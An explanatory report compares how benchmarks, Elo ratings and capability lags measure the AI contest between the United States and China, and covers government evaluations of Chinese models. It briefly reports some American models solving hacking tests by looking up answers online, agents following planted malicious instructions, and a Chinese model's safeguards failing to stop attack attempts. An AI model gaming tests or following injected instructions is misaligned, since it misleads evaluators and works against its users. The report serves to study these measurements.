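# How governments should measure AI competition with authoritarian states

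## What do governments mean by being ahead in AI?

Governments compare their country's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with that of rival states and use the results to justify many of their policies. The two main competitors are the United States and China. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, AI model development remains concentrated in these two countries, and most of the evidence on national leads concerns them. America's allies and partners matter largely as suppliers and customers. For example, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Russia has no developer whose models rank near the American or Chinese ones, and Western governments watch it mainly for its military use of AI in Ukraine.

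The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is the clearest official statement of the American view. It says that the United States already leads the world in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and that it should turn this lead into a lasting alliance. It also calls the contest a race for "global dominance" and likens it to the space race, in passages that appear with staff comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

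American officials and company leaders often describe the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian states. They argue that a lead in AI brings economic and military power, and that a one-party state would use that power against its own citizens and its neighbours. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Chinese officials have a similar fear. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system, and cited American models as examples of technology that now makes hacking easier. America's partners do not automatically support its pursuit of a lead. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed to a tension between calling for American dominance in public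 and asking allies to build on American technology, when several allies already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

### Four meanings of "ahead"

When officials say that a country is ahead in AI, they may mean its resources, the capability of its best model, its use of AI, or the results it gets. Resources go into models, people use the models, and that use is supposed to bring results, but a country can lose its lead at any step.

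Resources are the chips, electricity, money and skilled people that a country can devote to AI. The most discussed is compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States is well ahead in resources on most counts. Stanford HAI counted 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out government investment funds, so it probably understates China's effort. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is doubtful how much this helps. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power helps a country run less efficient chips but cannot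 replace the advanced chips it lacks.

Most headlines are about capability. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which every model is scored. They often express the gap between two countries as a capability lag, which is how many months ago the leader's best model was as capable as the rival's best model is now. Estimates of China's lag published in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months.

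Two practices make a lead in capability harder to interpret. The first is that many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An American company can build its product on a Chinese model, so the country that made a model may not be the one that profits from it. The second is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may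 fall behind*. If the agencies are right about its importance, part of China's standing on benchmarks depends on continued access to American models, and a small lag today is weaker evidence of what Chinese laboratories could do without that access.

Being ahead in use depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, an army or a state. Diffusion can be slow even where the technology is most advanced. The United States has the top-ranked models, but Stanford HAI ranks it only 24th in the share of its population using generative AI, at 28.3%. The Action Plan names slow adoption by large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of models, as the bottleneck.

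A country can lead on one measure of AI and trail on another, and factories are the clearest example. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts the American lead in models with China's lead in industrial robots. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Froman argues that Washington tends to define the race as one toward artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that surpasses human cognitive ability, while Beijing puts more of its effort into integrating smaller AI systems into production. The robot count is an imperfect measure of that effort because many industrial robots repeat a fixed programme and involve little AI. The count shows how automated Chinese factories are becoming, but it is only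 indirect evidence of how much AI they use.

Governments presumably want results in the end, meaning military power, economic growth and scientific discoveries that they would not otherwise have had. Results are also the hardest to observe. Stanford HAI cites studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but these gains are for particular jobs and can't be added up into a national lead over China. Froman raises a more basic doubt. If one country reached artificial general intelligence six months before the other, it is unclear what would have to happen in those six months to put it in a categorically different position.

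### Who does the measuring

In the US government, the task falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. It was also to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, publishing the findings where appropriate, and to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence, including hidden backdoors, where Americans use adversaries' AI systems.

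The White House's instruction for this last job is the one that bears most directly on national leads. CAISI is to evaluate the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition", a phrase the plan does not define. The first two items correspond to capability and to one part of use, the spread of foreign models. The instruction does not explicitly mention resources or results.

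CAISI's first major report under the plan shows how its staff interpreted the mandate. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST released in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and covered cost, security and adoption as well as performance. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. Despite these weaknesses, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed up the report by saying that "American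 AI dominates", which fits the performance results much better than the download figures. Lutnick's department also administers export controls and promotes American AI abroad, so CAISI measures a contest in which its parent department has a stake.

Intelligence agencies make their own assessments, most of them classified. The Action Plan directed them to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. It also asked the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for regular "AI net assessments" comparing how far American, rival and adversary security establishments have adopted AI. A net assessment compares how two sides' forces and institutions would fare against each other, rather than counting what each owns. Chilukuri observed that the United States has no permanent capacity to make such assessments of emerging technology, because the intelligence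 agencies cover foreign developments, the Commerce Department covers domestic ones, and their analysts seldom combine the two.

Outside government, the broadest source is the Stanford AI Index, published since 2017, which covers investment, research papers, patents, adoption and public opinion as well as model performance. Its editors describe it as independent, though its steering committee includes people from Anthropic and Google, and much of its data comes from companies. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, is narrower and combines many benchmarks into a single scale for tracking models over time. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes a ranking that journalists often quote and that changes quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American companies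 had released newer models. Within government, Britain's AI Security Institute tracks how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

Chinese institutions also publish comparisons, which deserve more attention than they get in Washington. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, and Peking University compile a Global AI Innovation Index of 46 countries. The 2025 edition gave the United States 77.97 points, China 58.01 and third-placed Britain 36.6, according to The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows*. The American lead had shrunk by only about two points in a year. The index is hard to dismiss as state propaganda because it ranks China so far behind the United States.

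Other Chinese rankings show how much the results depend on what the compilers choose to count. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, scores 40 countries on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) says that it too placed China second to the United States, and that China scored highest on inclusiveness. SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests models in Chinese, concluded in late 2024 that Chinese open-source models led the world, though it still found foreign models ahead in reasoning. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* attributes SuperCLUE's results partly to the choice of tests, since Chinese models do well on tests designed around Chinese-language strengths. American benchmarks presumably have biases of their own.

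### What rests on the answer

Export controls are the policy decision most closely tied to these measurements. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and both supporters and critics cite benchmark scores as evidence of whether the policy works. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models had nearly caught up on one benchmark, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the gains raised questions about the controls' usefulness. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already argued that a country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them on one project to train a competitive model, but cannot run many such projects or serve the finished model to a whole economy. On this argument, we should expect near-parity on benchmarks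 even if the controls work, and total compute is the better measure.

The other decisions draw on different meanings of "ahead". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was referring to capability when he cited Kimi K3's success as a reason not to slow American developers with regulation. For decisions about military adoption, being ahead refers to use, and the Action Plan asks the armed forces to adjust their own programmes in response to what rivals have adopted. For alliances, price and practical value may count for more than having the best model. Chilukuri recalled that the Chinese company Huawei often won contracts for mobile networks by offering finance, equipment and support in one package, and the Action Plan similarly proposes exporting American chips, models and applications together. Decisions about whether to slow down depend on the size of the lead. Amodei has proposed pacing,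 or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, but only by as much as the lead over China allows.

Analysts who accept the same figures still disagree about which of them a government should act on. The RAND commentary favours total compute, because compute limits how many AI systems an economy can put to work. Froman gives more weight to diffusion through industry. Qian, who writes about pacing, thinks frontier capability is what counts, and that most talk of Chinese advantages in electricity, talent or data confuses inputs with achievements and official ambitions with facts. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, since the three have different decisions in mind, but they also differ on substance. RAND assumes that American companies will make good use of their compute, and the United States' low rank in everyday use of AI gives at least some reason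 to doubt that they will do so quickly.

People also disagree about arms-race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one state must win before its rival does. Its defenders think it is accurate and that a country which ignores it will lose. Qian considers it largely a matter of anxiety. The people Qian met in Washington had no clear answer when asked how far ahead would be far enough, and without one, "get ahead first" can serve as a permanent objection to regulation. Chinese institutions reject the framing in public. The Fudan center's researchers present their country's approach as an alternative to a race for dominance, and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in September 2026 that the two countries compete in AI but have even greater scope to cooperate.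 China's leaders have also called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, so their practice is closer to the American one than their language suggests. Whether the framing does harm depends on whether it leads governments and companies to deploy AI sooner than they otherwise would, and with weaker safeguards.

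## How is a benchmark gap between two countries calculated?

Two findings from the spring of 2026 seem to contradict each other. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", and in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

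Stanford HAI and CAISI can both be right, because they measured different things. Stanford HAI took its figures from a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, while CAISI used tests with right and wrong answers. They also compared different models, and one expressed the gap as a percentage and the other as a length of time.

### Ratings from users' votes

The website is called Arena (formerly LMArena). A user types in a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns thousands of these votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one side beats the other. If the leader is d points ahead, the usual formula for its expected share of wins is

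1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. This 39-point difference means Claude should win about 56% of comparisons between the two, compared with 50% if they were equally good.

Stanford HAI got its 2.7% by dividing 39 by 1,464. This percentage has no real meaning, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would rise to 8.4%. In both cases, Claude would still win 56% of the time.

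The win rate is the better figure, and it shows a small gap. The gap was even smaller in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points, equivalent to a win rate of just under 51% for o1. But nearly all strong models have similar Arena ratings. In early 2026, the top 15 models spanned roughly 46 points, and the margins of error overlapped for many of them. The 39-point gap between the two countries' best models was therefore most of the distance between first place and fifteenth.

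One likely reason for the crowding is that many users bring ordinary requests, which any leading model handles well. Another is that voters cannot always tell whether an answer is correct. Stanford HAI notes that they may favour an answer for its length, its style or the order in which the answers appear. The report's ratings are adjusted for style, which should reduce this bias, but even perfectly adjusted votes would still measure preference rather than correctness.

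The March figures show that people who compare the two countries' best models without knowing which is which only slightly prefer the American one. This is a narrower conclusion than that the gap has "effectively closed". It is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers, but it is weak evidence about whether the two models are equally good at tasks such as breaking into a bank's network.

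### Scores from tests

CAISI's method comes from exam research. Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and its comparison of the two countries over time drew on 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It uses the simplest version of the theory, which has one parameter for each task:

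p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These odds equal e^(θ − δ). When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities. Using the formula therefore means assuming that a given lead in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, whether easy or hard.

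CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5, times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%.

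The factor of three is rounded. A later study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), defines the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. By that definition, 460 points multiply the odds by about 14, and the success rate in the example is still about 93%.

The same 460 points can look large or small, depending on the difficulty of the task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a hard task 10% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it 58% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves an easy one 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only improve on that by about nine percentage points. Easy tests therefore hide differences between strong models, as some of CAISI's results show:

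| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
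| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

Both models score close to 100% on the three mathematics contests, which leaves little room for a gap. This can't fully explain the small gaps, because the models are also only five points apart on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research-level science problems where neither is near the top of the scale. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scores about the same as it does on FrontierScience but leads by 34 points. The American lead seems much bigger in some kinds of work than in others, and a formula with a single capability number for each model has to average over these differences.

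The factor of 12.5 is also larger than the table might suggest. On the cybersecurity benchmark of 285 difficult hacking challenges, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of only about five. This is partly because the formula applies to one task at a time, while a benchmark's total includes many tasks that both models solve and many that neither solves, which dilute the difference.

The overall gap depends on how much each benchmark counts. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. If we apply this rule to the nine benchmarks in the table, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 count for a fifth of the total and each mathematics contest for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks with the widest gaps then carry half of the weight, although they are only a third of the benchmarks. One of them is the cybersecurity benchmark, where CAISI estimated DeepSeek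 V4 Pro's score from a subset of the attempts.

CAISI committed to these tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make the Chinese model look weak. Still, someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could weight the results differently and find a much smaller gap. CAISI's stated margin of error, 28 points either way for each model, covers only the statistical uncertainty of the estimates, not disagreement over how to weight the tests. That uncertainty alone would put the ratio of the odds between about 10 and 16.

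To turn the scores into a lag, CAISI looked for the American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months. Epoch AI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5, giving them 149 and 150 points respectively on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different set of benchmarks from CAISI's.

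When the leader releases a new model, the gap in points jumps but the lag in months does not. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. If CAISI had used Claude Opus 4.6 for the comparison, as Stanford HAI did, the gap would have been 199 points instead of 460, or about three times the odds instead of 12.5 times. The lag would still have been eight months, because it is counted from GPT-5's release.

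This also helps explain why the spring 2026 measurements disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of American model, since GPT-5.5 was not yet available when Stanford HAI took its ratings from Arena in March. But even with Claude Opus 4.6 as the American model, the threefold difference in the odds of solving a task is a much wider gap than the 1.25 to 1 odds of winning a vote. Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the difference between asking people which answer they like and checking which answer is right.

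### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index has tracked the two countries for longer than CAISI has. Like CAISI's scale, it has an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 points to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. American models therefore took about fourteen months to gain those twenty points.

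Epoch AI calculates China's lag on a given day by taking the highest score of any Chinese model available by then and finding the last time the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. It repeats this for every day and averages the results. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the average lag was seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model that led the index in this period was American.

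Votes and tests appear to have given different results before 2026 as well. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 Arena points of the best American model, but China was still at least four months behind by Epoch AI's measure.

In 2026 Epoch AI made a similar calculation for open-weight models against closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. This is a reasonable stand-in for China against the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, though Alibaba, for example, keeps some of its strongest models closed. From January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind, which Epoch AI reported as a four-month lag.

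Four months looks too short. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes almost seven months.

Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. A model's score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculates all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag would have been six months. The rest of the difference probably arises because the frontier jumps with each new release rather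 than moving along a straight line.

Both rules are valid. The lenient one suits a government worried about how soon a rival might have a dangerous capability, because it gives the rival the benefit of the doubt. The strict one is closer to a best guess about where the rival stands. Ministers should know that one adviser can report a gap of four months and another a gap of six months from the same data.

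Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. The second problem also affects CAISI's estimate, which compares publicly released models. A lag between public models is a better guide to what customers can buy than to what the laboratories have.

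Even under a fixed rule, the lag in months grows when neither country releases a model. On Epoch AI's figures, the best Chinese model of July 2026, Kimi K3, scored 157.3, between the scores of two OpenAI models from early February and early March, so it was four to five and a half months behind at release. No Chinese model in the data had passed it by the end of August, by which time the lag had grown by another month and a half. The distance to the leading American model, Claude Fable 5, was about 5 points on both dates. A single reading can therefore overstate the lag just before a major Chinese release or understate it just after, which is a good reason to prefer an average over many days.

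### Why a month is not a fixed amount of progress

Expressing a gap in months avoids the arbitrary zero, but how much capability a month represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving, and it has been moving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years before early 2026 as in the two years before that, and the change dates to April 2024. Epoch AI found that scores for models without step-by-step reasoning rose about 6 points a year. At that rate a seven-month lag was worth 3.5 points, and at 14 points a year it is worth more than 8.

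METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, in eight months. At METR's estimate for earlier years, a doubling every seven months, they would grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in the same period.

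Suppose the leading country's best model can complete tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model of a rival eight months behind could complete tasks of about 11 hours at the slower pace, but only about five hours at the faster one. The lag is the same in both cases, but the rival's model is much further behind at the faster pace. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the factor of 4.7 may not hold for other kinds of work.

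A constant lag in months therefore does not mean a constant lead in capability. If progress is accelerating and the lag stays at eight months, the capability gap is growing. A shrinking lag also does not prove that the rival is catching up in capability. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. The midpoint fell from eight months to five and a half. If the frontier had been moving about one and a half times as fast at the time of the later estimate, the capability gap would have been about the same in both periods.

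The lag is also not a forecast of how long the rival will take to match today's best American model. Restrictions on chips could slow the rival down, and distillation or published research could speed it up.

### The standings in late 2026

Most lags published since the summer of 2026 are between four and seven months, and much of the variation comes from choices like those described above. When the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* put it about four months behind, because a comparable Western model had come out in February. The article added that the true lag was probably longer, since Chinese models had done worse on held-out tests, whose tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi thought one could argue for four to seven months, but only by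 counting from public release dates and leaving out Anthropic's Mythos models, which were among the strongest available anywhere. Mozilla estimated a lag of four months for open-weight models in general, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Some lags cover only one domain. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied the index method to cybersecurity and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In November, Tom's Hardware wrongly cited this result as the general gap between GLM-5.3 and an American model. The same article mentioned a gap of up to nine months. That number is a projection of what could happen if tighter controls on chips and distillation hold Chinese developers back, and no test has yet produced it.

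Journalists and analysts still often give the gap as a percentage, and percentages vary even more than lags. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June 2026, down from 9% in May and from 10% to 15% over the previous year. For the same month, Hindustan Times put Claude Fable 5 about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on the average of tests run by Artificial Analysis. Unlike Elo ratings, such averages have a natural zero, because a model can fail every task, but the percentage still depends on how difficult the tests are. The gap shrinks if the compilers add tests that every leading model passes and widens if they add tests that only the best models pass.

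In the most recent overall ranking, from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The American score was about 38% higher than the Chinese one, up from 17% in June.

At least part of this increase is real, because American companies released much stronger models in the autumn. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its method a few weeks earlier, adding benchmarks on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The two percentages therefore come from different tests as well as different models, and they alone do not show how much each contributed to the increase. Separating the two effects would require scoring the June models by the November method.

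## How far can a rival's test scores be trusted?

DeepSeek and CAISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months. CAISI put the lag at eight months. There is no sign that DeepSeek misreported its results, since CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, the science exam GPQA-Diamond, and got the same score. The two estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests.

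### Who chooses the tests

CAISI's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 show where the extra six months came from. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Claude on six public tests of software, science and mathematics. It scored slightly higher on four of them, and trailed by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSeek's own report did not cover the other three tests, on which V4 Pro was well behind. It scored 46% to Claude's 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 44% to 60% on PortBench, and 32% to 46% on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond.

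One possible reason is that DeepSeek trained on questions from public tests, or on close copies of them. This would raise its scores on those tests but not on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose tasks are held out. It can't be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on a public website. DeepSeek may also have published the results that made it look good, as most companies would. Or the model may be worse at puzzles, hacking and rewriting programs than at science and mathematics. CAISI's results do not separate these explanations. To do that, testers would have to write new questions in the style of a public test and see which models' scores fell.

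The pattern recurred in June with GLM-5.2. Its developer, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and that it was significantly weaker than even Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI does not seem to have made the tests needlessly hard. For the mathematics tests, it used instructions that Zhipu had written for the model, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

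American models' scores need checking too. When CAISI staff read models' attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, they found three cases where GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, and one where OpenAI's o3 had. They found no such cases among the Chinese models they checked.

Even a secret and honestly run test may not measure the ability it is named after, which researchers call the problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Where the designers had defined what they were measuring, almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% came with error margins or statistical tests for comparing models. The review gives the example of AIME, a school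 mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

These percentages are rough, because pairs of reviewers who judged the same paper agreed only moderately. They also describe older benchmarks, and CAISI does better in at least one respect, since it publishes error margins. But its suite still includes a mock version of AIME, and, more generally, its tests may not measure the abilities it assigns them to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a standard check, which is that tests of the same ability should give broadly similar results. CAISI's two software tests differ on the size of the American lead, which is 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 on PortBench. The size of any national lead cited in "software engineering"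 therefore depends heavily on which test is used.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, along with its results on 35 benchmarks. According to a count by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Arena's voters preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see) and ranked it level with GPT-5.6 Sol for text.

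Of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, 24 measured vision or work as a software agent. None covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and they included little advanced mathematics. On Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3 had caught up in coding, but that Moonshot's results could not show it was better overall than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

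Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Kimi K3 third on its index, but that rank also depended on the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on this index, compared with more than four months on Epoch AI's. The Korea Times reported in September that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, though the model had not become any worse. A rank shows how many models are ahead but not by how much, so a country with several leading developers can quickly push a rival's model down the table.

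A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their main test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build an attack using a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model earns partial credit for each of 16 milestones. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the best American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20.

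Kimi K3 scored about two-fifths of the American score when given partial credit, but it completed no attacks. Completed attacks matter more if the worry is a model acting alone, though partial credit may matter more if a skilled hacker could finish what the model starts.

The size of the gap also depends on which American models one chooses. The assessment did not name the best ones, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published two weeks earlier, gives ExploitBench scores for some others:

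| Model | CAISI report, 8 July | Joint assessment, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | not listed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | not listed |
| Best American models (average) | not listed | 76% |

GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports, so small differences between columns mean little. Still, Kimi K3 was only six to nine points behind two American models that were seven to twelve weeks older, and 44 points behind the newest. Most of the gap that made headlines opened within about three months.

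The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

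The agencies called their results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, because the model's hosting set-up limited which tests they could run. The simulated network had no defenders and included a route deliberately built for the attacker. The agencies also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. The comparison therefore shows what each country's technology can do, not what a hacker could get from it. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

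Irregular, a private testing company, reached a similar but slightly more favourable result. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that no publicly tested model had solved by the end of 2025. The best closed models began solving them in early 2026, which suggests that Kimi K3 was several months behind. Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest suite, which require finding new vulnerabilities in real software.

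American officials treated the joint assessment as good news. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited it, and David Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi should stop and that President Trump's light approach to regulation was working, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks had also cited Kimi K3's success to argue against regulation, so he used both the model's strengths and its weaknesses to support the same policy. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, used the assessment to argue the opposite. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited the finding on safeguards as a security risk and asked what the department would do about it.

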